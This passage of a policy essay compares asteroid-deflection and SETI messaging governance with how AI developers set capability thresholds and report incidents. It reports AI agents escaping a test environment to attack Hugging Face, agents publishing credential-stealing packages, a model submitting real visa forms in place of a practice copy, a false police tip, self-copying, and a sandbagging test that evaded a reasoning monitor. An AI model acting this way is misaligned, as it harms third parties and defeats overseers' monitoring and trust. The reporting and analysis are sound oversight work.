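The remaining possibility is that whoever can act does so. In 2016 slides titled *Legal Issues in Planetary Defense*, Line Drube and Alan Harris of the German Aerospace Center asked SMPAG's members whether a country would need any authorisation to defend itself. It probably would not for an ordinary ramming mission, because no treaty forbids one. According to Kendal and colleagues, a country that felt it could not depend on others would probably go ahead anyway. Johnson is sympathetic and quotes the World Health Organization's Michael Ryan, who said early in the COVID-19 pandemic that "speed trumps perfection".

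Speed is a good reason to let a capable country start building a spacecraft, but a weaker reason to let it decide alone which way to push the asteroid, because countries can discuss that during construction. The UN Security Council's approval matters most for a nuclear mission, which would otherwise be unlawful for most of the countries able to attempt it. For other missions, an agreement on compensation would probably do more good than a new body with the power to authorise them.

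### Could someone misuse deflection?

The astronomer Carl Sagan warned in the 1990s that a technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Kendal and colleagues report that specialists have mostly discounted the idea of using asteroids as weapons. An attacker would have to find a suitable asteroid, aim it precisely and wait years for it to hit, and any country able to do this would have quicker weapons. Astronomers everywhere could also watch the orbit change.

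A deflection programme is more likely to provide cover for ordinary weapons. A rocket that can ram an asteroid resembles one that can destroy a satellite, and a laser that vaporises rock could also blind a spacecraft. Green's *Planetary Defense* (2018) discusses the use of asteroids as a pretext and how to weigh that risk against the asteroid threat. Existing nuclear missiles would be of little use against asteroids because they cannot escape Earth's gravity. A country would have to mount a nuclear device on a deep-space rocket, and its rivals would have to take its word about the purpose. Kendal and colleagues want international control of such systems, with both civilian and military oversight.

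A spacecraft could also put a harmless asteroid on course for Earth by accident. If an asteroid goes through certain small regions of space, called keyholes, as it passes close to Earth, it will hit Earth on a later pass, and a spacecraft could nudge it into one. Several teams have proposed missions to Apophis for 2029. Byers and Boley consider Apophis relatively safe from such an accident but would like SMPAG's experts to vet such plans, although SMPAG could only give an opinion and could not stop a launch.

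### The rule on replies

The corresponding rule for signals is Principle 7 of the 2026 Declaration of Principles. After a confirmed detection, SETI researchers should take part in international consultations on whether to reply and what to say. These should go through the UN and other broadly representative bodies, and nobody should reply until the consultations have finished. The International Academy of Astronautics left the procedure to "a separate agreement, declaration, or arrangement".

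It had made almost the same promise in 1989, when the International Academy of Astronautics adopted its first Declaration. Members of the Academy's SETI committee tried to keep that promise, starting work in 1992 on what had become, by 1995, the *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. Under the draft, consultations would take place in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space and other organisations. They would be open to all interested countries and would aim for consensus recommendations. The General Assembly would then consider making the decision. According to the position paper behind the draft, which the SETI League hosts, the same questions arise if someone wants to send a message before any detection.

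Garrett and colleagues record that the committee's members presented the draft and the 1989 Declaration to the UN space committee in 2000. No government took up the proposal, and the UN never created a procedure. Asteroid specialists were more successful with the same UN committee in 2013, but they asked for networks of agencies that already worked together, whereas the SETI researchers had asked governments to negotiate about an event that might never happen.

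In 2010 signatories promised not to reply to a signal without the "guidance and consent" of a body such as the UN. The 2026 text no longer mentions consent. Researchers must wait for the outcome of the consultations, but it is unclear what they should do if the talks collapse or if no government agrees to hold any.

A long wait before replying to a signal would at least do little harm. A reply to senders 200 light years away would take 200 years to arrive, so ten years of argument would add only 5%. A rule of "no action until everyone has been consulted" is therefore tolerable for signals, but it is dangerous for asteroids because a delay of a few years can remove the only chance to act. Delay would also matter more for a probe inside the Solar System, the case that worried Loeb.

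### The dispute over sending messages first

The Declaration does not cover METI, or messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, which means sending messages before anyone has detected a signal. A footnote excludes it.

In *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI* (2016), Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board who strongly supports listening for signals, argues that governments should ban sending messages to extraterrestrial civilisations. He reasons that humans have been able to signal across interstellar distances for less than a century, whereas other civilisations could be millions of years old, so whoever receives a message will almost certainly be far more advanced. If they were hostile, they might be able to destroy humanity from a distance. Nobody knows how likely that is, and Gertz argues that a few astronomers have no right to take the risk for everyone. He quotes Michael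 Michaud, who drafted the 1989 Declaration, as saying that deliberately drawing attention to ourselves "is not science, but policy".

Gertz would make it a crime under national law to deliberately send other stars a signal stronger than a television tower's. Exceptions would need the Security Council's approval. He does not expect anyone to go to prison, partly because the directors and staff of large transmitters would refuse to take part in a crime.

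Douglas Vakoch, who heads METI International, and other supporters reply that Earth is already detectable. Radio and television signals have been leaking into space for about a century, and oxygen has made Earth's atmosphere look unusual for some two billion years. A civilisation able to cross interstellar space and do harm could probably have noticed one or the other. They argue that silence therefore gives no protection against dangerous civilisations, and that a message might persuade a cautious one to answer.

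Gertz thinks this argument overstates the importance of the leakage. It has reached only the 12,000 to 15,000 stars within 100 light years, and it is so weak that anyone there would need a gigantic receiver to pick it up. A focused beam is far easier to detect. But his own argument assumes listeners with almost unlimited technology, who are the most likely to have such a receiver. The supporters' argument also fails to cover a civilisation that could do harm but has never looked closely at Earth. Earth's existing detectability reduces the extra risk from sending a message, but not necessarily to zero, and neither side has any data on how hostile the listeners might be.

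Gertz also finds it illogical to promise consultation before replying to a signal while sending messages freely before one is detected. The distinction has some logic, because a reply goes to someone known to exist, while most messages to stars picked from a catalogue will probably reach nobody. But if one did arrive, the consequences for everyone else would be the same, and the senders might not find out for decades.

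His legal case is weaker. According to Gertz, Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty already requires international consultation before any experiment that could harm the Earth. But the consultation clause that Byers and Boley quote applies only when a country expects an activity in space to interfere harmfully with other countries' activities there. A court would have to read it very broadly to cover a radio transmission from the ground, and Gertz concedes that the treaty does not explicitly deal with activities on Earth.

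One of Gertz's proposals would also hinder planetary defence. Asteroid radars send part of their beam past the asteroid into deep space. Gertz would have astronomers stop transmitting whenever the asteroid passes in front of a star or crosses the plane of the Milky Way. They could then lose their only chance to measure an asteroid like 2024 YR4. An exception for dangerous asteroids would not have helped with 2024 YR4, because nobody yet knew it was important.

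### Who consulted and who did not

People have sent messages to other stars for more than fifty years. The best known include these:

| Year | Message | Sender and transmitter | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Arecibo message | Frank Drake and colleagues, Arecibo, Puerto Rico | Star cluster M13, about 25,000 light years away |
| 1999 and 2003 | Cosmic Call | A private company with the astronomer Alexander Zaitsev, Yevpatoria, Crimea | Nine stars |
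| 2001 | Teen Age Message | Zaitsev and a group of Russian teenagers, Yevpatoria | Six stars |
| 2008 | "Across the Universe", a Beatles song | NASA, a dish near Madrid | Polaris |
| 2008 | A Message from Earth | The social network Bebo, Yevpatoria | Gliese 581, about 20 light years away |
| 2009 | Hello from Earth | An Australian science magazine, a NASA dish near Canberra | Gliese 581 |
| 2017 and 2018 | Sónar Calling | METI International and a music festival, an antenna near Tromsø, Norway | Luyten's Star, about 12 light years away |

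None of the senders went through the kind of international consultation described in the 1995 draft. No government had adopted the draft, so they broke no binding rule. Still, all but the first of the messages were sent after the draft was written, and one came from NASA, a government agency known for following procedures. The messages to Gliese 581 should arrive in about 2029, and the first to Luyten's Star in about 2030.

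The expectation of consultation has had some effect on people close to SETI. Gertz says that METI's supporters generally accept the rule on replies, although they have not yet had to give anything up to follow it because there has been no signal to answer. Breakthrough Initiatives, which funds the Breakthrough Listen search, made a more tangible concession in 2015, when it announced a competition to design a message and pledged not to transmit any until after a wide debate about the risks. It depended on the goodwill of the astronomers who objected to transmitting, whereas a social network or a music festival had little to fear from their disapproval.

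Control by the owners of transmitters could be more effective than any declaration, since a sender needs their equipment. But the owners would have to act together, because a refusal in one country achieves little if the sender can ask in another. In 2016 METI International was hoping to use observatories such as Arecibo, and a year later it sent its first message from Norway. Gertz suggests a treaty among the few countries with suitable transmitters as an alternative to a global one.

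Countries have treated consultation about space in much the same way. Before the DART mission, the United States informed SMPAG and consulted other countries, but it did not ask for their consent. Consulting without seeking consent was easy because the mission could not have sent the asteroid towards Earth. In 2007, China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, scattering thousands of pieces of debris. Gertz calls this a gross violation of the Outer Space Treaty and notes that other countries condemned China but did not punish it.

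Unenforced consultation is likely to work better for asteroid deflection than for radio messages, because deflection takes much longer. A deflection mission needs years of work and a large rocket, and other agencies' astronomers can check its effect on the orbit. Objectors would have time to find out, propose changes and put pressure on the government concerned. A radio message may take only minutes to send, and by the time anyone objects, nobody can call it back.

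## How AI developers decide that a threshold is crossed

AI developers try to decide in advance what they will do when a model becomes able to cause serious harm. They make promises of the form "if a model can do X, then we will do Y", which people who work on AI policy call if-then commitments. A developer's frontier safety framework lists these commitments and explains how the developer will find out whether a model can do X.

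People with different forecasts can agree on an if-then commitment because it sets the response to an event without requiring a prediction of when the event will happen. Someone who thinks no model will ever help a novice make a weapon loses nothing by promising safeguards if one does.

An AI developer's threshold is the same kind of commitment as the 1% threshold for asteroid warnings. However, three centres separately calculate an asteroid's impact probability, whereas an AI developer usually defines the dangerous ability, chooses the tests, runs most of them and announces whether the threshold has been crossed.

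### From a definition to a verdict

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer usually announces which dangerous abilities it will test for, what level will trigger a response and which safeguards will then apply. It repeats the tests at set intervals. The paper compares these frameworks to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. The EU's code of practice also asks developers to define at least one level that no current model has reached and to estimate when their models will pass it, so that authorities can plan their response.

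OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 define thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in similar terms. A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a new model.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes all the engineering without a human |
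| Anthropic | CB-1: could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | CB-2: could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons |

Both companies put these models above the lower threshold and below the higher one. They cannot test the definitions directly, since nobody will ask novices to build a weapon, so they measure abilities that a weapon-maker would need. OpenAI thinks novices mainly lack practical laboratory skill, and it runs four tests of that. It compares the model's scores with those of human experts, and it published these results for three of the tests:

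| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 questions on virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The last column counts every refusal as a success, as a safety margin. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, so scoring refusals as wrong answers could underestimate what a model can do. Astra passed three of the four tests on this measure, but would have failed the third if refusals had counted as wrong answers. OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution, although it says further laboratory studies might change its mind.

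Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 relies less on fixed numbers. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, expert teams used the model on difficult research tasks and graders scored their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that no team's work has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders thought the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic does not say what score would have put it above, and he calls such assessments "a function of vibes". Outsiders can check a fixed number more easily, but the value of OpenAI's numbers depends on how well it has guessed what novices lack.

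### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI's framework also has a Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws and develop working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI acted before it was sure that GPT-6 Astra met either condition. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions in all uses where Astra could act on its own, including training. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a cyber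 test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

OpenAI gave its definite verdict on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. On this test, Astra far outperformed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unreported flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

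OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical and four weeks after the first notice. The rating allows release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI also makes that judgement itself. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for its predecessor. Astra did not refuse the remaining requests, about one in twelve, though separate filters might have stopped them. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and it held back some large training runs for future versions until 28 August.

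More outside evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came on 1 December, when the UK government's AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest test, an attack on a simulated company network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had not deliberately planted a way into the network. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute considers the result consistent with the Critical rating for both models. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models' safeguards were off, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2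 Astra a head start.

The security company Irregular reports more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, labelled "Elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

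The British result mostly supports the second condition, since the models carried out a complete attack on a well-secured network. It is weaker evidence for the first, because one simulated network is not "many" real systems. Someone reading the definition strictly could have waited for more proof. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, which delayed its own product, so its verdict is easier to trust than a finding that no threshold had been crossed.

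### Anthropic's doubling of progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is unusual because a company can cross it without any one model doing so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out its two conditions. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace at which AI improves, so that one year brings two years of progress at the baseline pace. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further. Anthropic meets the second condition if it observes such a doubling or expects one.

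Anthropic came close to the threshold in the summer. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. The public statement was accurate but didn't tell readers how close the estimate was to the threshold, or how uncertain. The evaluator METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. At that rate, a year of work produces what would once have taken 23.6 months, about eleven days short of the threshold.

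METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's wider study, published the same day, put the pace at about twice the earlier one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. A year's work might therefore be worth anything from 13 to 35 months at the earlier pace, a range too wide to show whether Anthropic is above or below 2.

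In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider that the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it amended the prospectus it had filed with the US securities regulator to say that the company had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than by what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a line from the prospectus stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

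Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about where research is heading. This reading resolves the contradiction but makes the system card less informative, since the second condition was never about a single model. Mowshowitz thinks the card was wrong, because METR had estimated a near-doubling only days before. METR's own test of the model is relevant only to the first condition. METR (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

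Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, so it released the model without the additional measures that a crossing would call for. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that both names refer to the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

Anthropic's determination in the prospectus has led to less visible action than OpenAI's did. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more reports. Its policy for this situation includes recording all critical AI development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and testing its models more thoroughly for hidden problems. Zinner reports that the policy also recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, but that Anthropic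 writes "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

There is good reason to use expectations, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for proof of acceleration will find out late. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that this had happened to it before. An asteroid's impact probability is also a forecast, and people act on it without waiting for an impact. But any competent astronomer can recompute that forecast from published positions, whereas Anthropic has not told the public which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

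### Tests that wear out

Once models pass nearly all of a test, it can no longer show the upper limit of their ability. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish how capable the model was. It judged the model unlikely to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on information from Anthropic. In biology, OpenAI is retiring two of its three tests for the Critical threshold and may retire two of the four for High. Experts took five months to build the British institute's cyber test network. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute expected the network to remain unbeaten for some time, but the models beat it the first time they tried.

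Tests that have become too easy weaken findings that a model is safe more than findings that it is dangerous. A model that breaks into a secure network has shown that it can, but one that fails a test may only have lacked the right tools or instructions. OpenAI therefore calls its results a lower bound on what its models can do. When a model passes every test, testers who want to argue that it is still below a threshold have to rely on other evidence.

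That other evidence can be poor. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim of low risk from automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them. People are also bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. When Anthropic reported that its staff had become four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast. Productivity also differs from progress, and Anthropic's policy distinguishes doubling one from doubling the other.

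Unlike an asteroid, a model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it is inclined to hide its abilities, but the result still weakens any verdict that depends on a low score.

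Honest testers can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) gives an example. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. By contrast, astronomers' centres differed by only a fraction of a percentage point on the impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4, and they could compare methods until they knew why.

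### Models and evidence that outsiders cannot see

The evaluator METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Over 11 weeks it interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on unreleased models, although Anthropic restricted its access to the models themselves. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

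That is a serious reason, since publishing the details could speed up the research that the threshold is about. Withholding them also means the public has to trust METR's conclusion without being able to repeat its analysis. METR was allowed to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

Outsiders have even less chance to check a model they do not know exists. Bello cites a September paper in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warn that systems that automate AI research will be used first inside the companies that develop them. Outsiders are therefore least likely to see the models that are most likely to cross a threshold for automated AI research. OpenAI's August notice shows that a company can choose to report on an unreleased model.

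### Who may move the line

Developers revise their own thresholds, sometimes soon after a model reaches them. Bello describes a case at Anthropic, whose threshold for chemical and biological weapons was a model's ability to "significantly help" certain groups create and use them. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that a new model met this wording "under a very literal reading", but said the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May. The French non-profit CeSIA concluded that a safety floor "that each lab can move on its own isn't a floor." Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for new weapons and automated research.

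Developers can reasonably want some flexibility. They wrote the first thresholds before anyone had seen a model with these abilities, and some of the wording turned out to be too loose. Keeping that wording would mean imposing expensive safeguards on a model that does not pose the danger in question, or leaving a real danger outside the definition. OpenAI says its new biology tests measure the relevant threats better than the tests they replace. A company may also fear that a strict promise will let less careful rivals take the lead, which is one way to read Anthropic's refusal to commit on its own.

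When astronomers revised the Torino scale in 2004, they rewrote its descriptions but left the calculations alone, so no asteroid's rating fell. Anthropic's May revision changed the test itself, a month after the company had conceded that a model arguably met the old one. The new wording may well be better, but Anthropic both benefited from the change and approved it. An outside reviewer with the power to object would have made the change more credible.

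Governments could set the threshold themselves, as the EU has partly done. Its AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training takes more than 10^25 calculations. A company can count calculations before training ends, and the count does not depend on how a test is designed. But the count is only a proxy for what the model can do, and under the code of practice, each company defines its own levels of risk. Governments also change their thresholds. Bello notes that in 2025 the United States revoked an order requiring developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

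### The dispute over "super intelligence"

In 2026 the US government began using "superintelligence", the word for one of the most important thresholds, as a name for AI in general. In an executive order of 29 September, President Trump defined "Super Intelligence" as the technologies already covered by the term "artificial intelligence". The order's stated reason is that the most advanced systems do far more than imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence. The government has also pressed its partners to adopt the term. In October the chair of the International Monetary Fund's steering committee avoided both names and wrote of "advanced intelligence technologies".

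Bello objects that the new usage removes a distinction people may need later. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for something that does not yet exist, which Bengio describes as AI "smarter than humans across the board". If every chatbot is already a super intelligence, people can no longer use the word to signal that a more capable system has arrived and needs closer checks.

The change has little effect on frontier safety frameworks, because their thresholds describe particular abilities, such as helping a novice make a weapon, and do not depend on the word "superintelligence". It could cause more trouble in laws and treaties. A government that wanted to restrict "superintelligence" would now have to explain that it did not mean all AI, and two governments could agree to the same wording with different systems in mind. Governments could avoid this by naming the abilities that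 concern them, but they would then have to agree on how to test for those abilities.

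## Who is told and who can act when an AI threshold is crossed

Once a developer concludes that its model has crossed a threshold, it has to decide whom to tell. In 2026 OpenAI announced its rating of GPT-6 Astra on its website, while Anthropic put its clearest statement about automated research in a prospectus for investors. Neither used a notification chain like the one for asteroid warnings. Lawmakers have started to build such chains for AI, but most of the duties they have created apply only after something has gone wrong.

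### Reporting duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

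California passed its law, SB 53, in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the thinking behind it: the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, gives officials some means of checking them, and collects evidence for later laws. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

| Rule | Trigger | Who must be told | Deadline | Legal force |
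|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, incidents | A serious incident | The AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The Act binds; the code is voluntary |
| EU AI Act, new models | Training takes more than 10^25 calculations | The European Commission | Two weeks | Binding |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to the police or another authority if someone is in imminent danger | Binding |
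| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident | State officials | 72 hours | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| White House demand of October 2026 | An incident involving a developer's models | Federal officials, by a process still being designed in October | Immediately | No penalties announced |

### Incidents that the laws miss

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them joined the attack. It was the best-known AI incident of the year, but it did not clearly fall under either the Californian or the European law.

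SB 53 lists four categories of critical safety incident, and LawAI points out that three of them cover only events that have already caused physical harm. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. The "catastrophic risk" category requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer would struggle to judge with confidence. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that Californian officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold.

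The European definition may not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Lawmakers wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. It covers serious harm to "property", which seems to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none. The Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, but its guidelines do not bind the courts. It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to models that are not on the EU market. The model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, during the incident.

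OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office anyway. But it did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages. Some of these tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects that the unclear definition is partly to blame. What European regulators learned in those months depended on how OpenAI chose to read the law.

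LawAI recommends that California list events that developers must report even if nobody is hurt, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. Developers would also report near misses. An executive order already directs Californian officials to propose a wider definition of reportable events. Officials would then receive many reports of events that led to no harm, as astronomers do with asteroids at Torino level 1. This is acceptable because the reports go to specialists and need not alarm the public.

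A duty on leading developers still does not cover models that anyone can download. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from device to device. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites this as a reason for independent reporting that goes beyond the largest developers. Often no developer will be monitoring a downloaded model, so reports about it would have to come from victims and security researchers.

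### Reporting an ability before it does harm

A test result does not trigger any of these incident duties. If a developer finds that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and nobody has used it that way, there is no incident to report.

The EU comes closest to requiring notice of a crossed threshold. Developers must notify it within two weeks when a model's training passes 10^25 calculations. The notice arrives early but reports only the size of the training run. Developers who sign the code of practice also send the AI Office their test results. In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of models. The summary has to cover only the assessments a developer chose to do, so a developer can limit what the state learns by doing fewer of them.

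LawAI proposes replacing these summaries with fuller quarterly reports that would include any finding that a model has reached, or is likely to reach, an ability that could pose a catastrophic risk. If a risk rose well above the last reported level, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the state. In June a member of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

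Requiring developers to report new AI abilities, as well as incidents, can help officials prepare for misuse before an attack. But the developer usually decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and a company that must report a finding within 24 hours has a reason to delay making it. Incidents are easier to establish because an outsider can often see that a break-in happened. A duty to report abilities would therefore work much better if someone other than the developer ran some of the tests.

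### The White House demand

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed.

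The White House's task force on AI, called the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But its statement to the news site Axios named no penalties or means of enforcement. It also told companies to report before settling how they should do so. A few days later, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. So far the demand looks like political pressure rather than a legal duty, though a company that depends on the government's goodwill would be unwise to ignore it.

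On 16 October three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published more detailed and explicitly voluntary advice. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agencies advise developers to keep evidence, coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and share information with the public.

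The United States now has a broad definition of an AI incident, which would probably cover both the visa applications and the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody is required to follow it. California imposes a binding duty, but it uses a very narrow definition.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

In another case that Anthropic disclosed in October, most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the problem. In July a Claude model sent the Philadelphia Police Department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer reports that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the incident.

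Nearly all of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. Once the company noticed it, telling the police took perhaps another week or two. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so it would have made little difference even if the law had covered the case. It almost certainly did not, because nobody was hurt. Faster detection could have saved two months, whereas a 72-hour deadline might have saved about a week.

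The model filed the first visa application in May and the other 19 in August, and Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October. If somebody had noticed the first one before August, Anthropic could probably have prevented the rest. LawAI therefore wants California to require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without such a rule, companies have a reason not to look for incidents if the reporting deadline starts only when they discover one.

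More candid reporting also exposes companies to legal risk. Hoefer notes that an account of what engineers knew, and when, helps others prevent the next incident but could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that regulators could go further and protect companies from sanctions if they report, as in aviation. That would be fair for near misses but is harder to defend where someone has been harmed, since the victims may have no other way to hold the company to account.

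### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September, ten days before the disclosures, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the system of controls that each company should set up:

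- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

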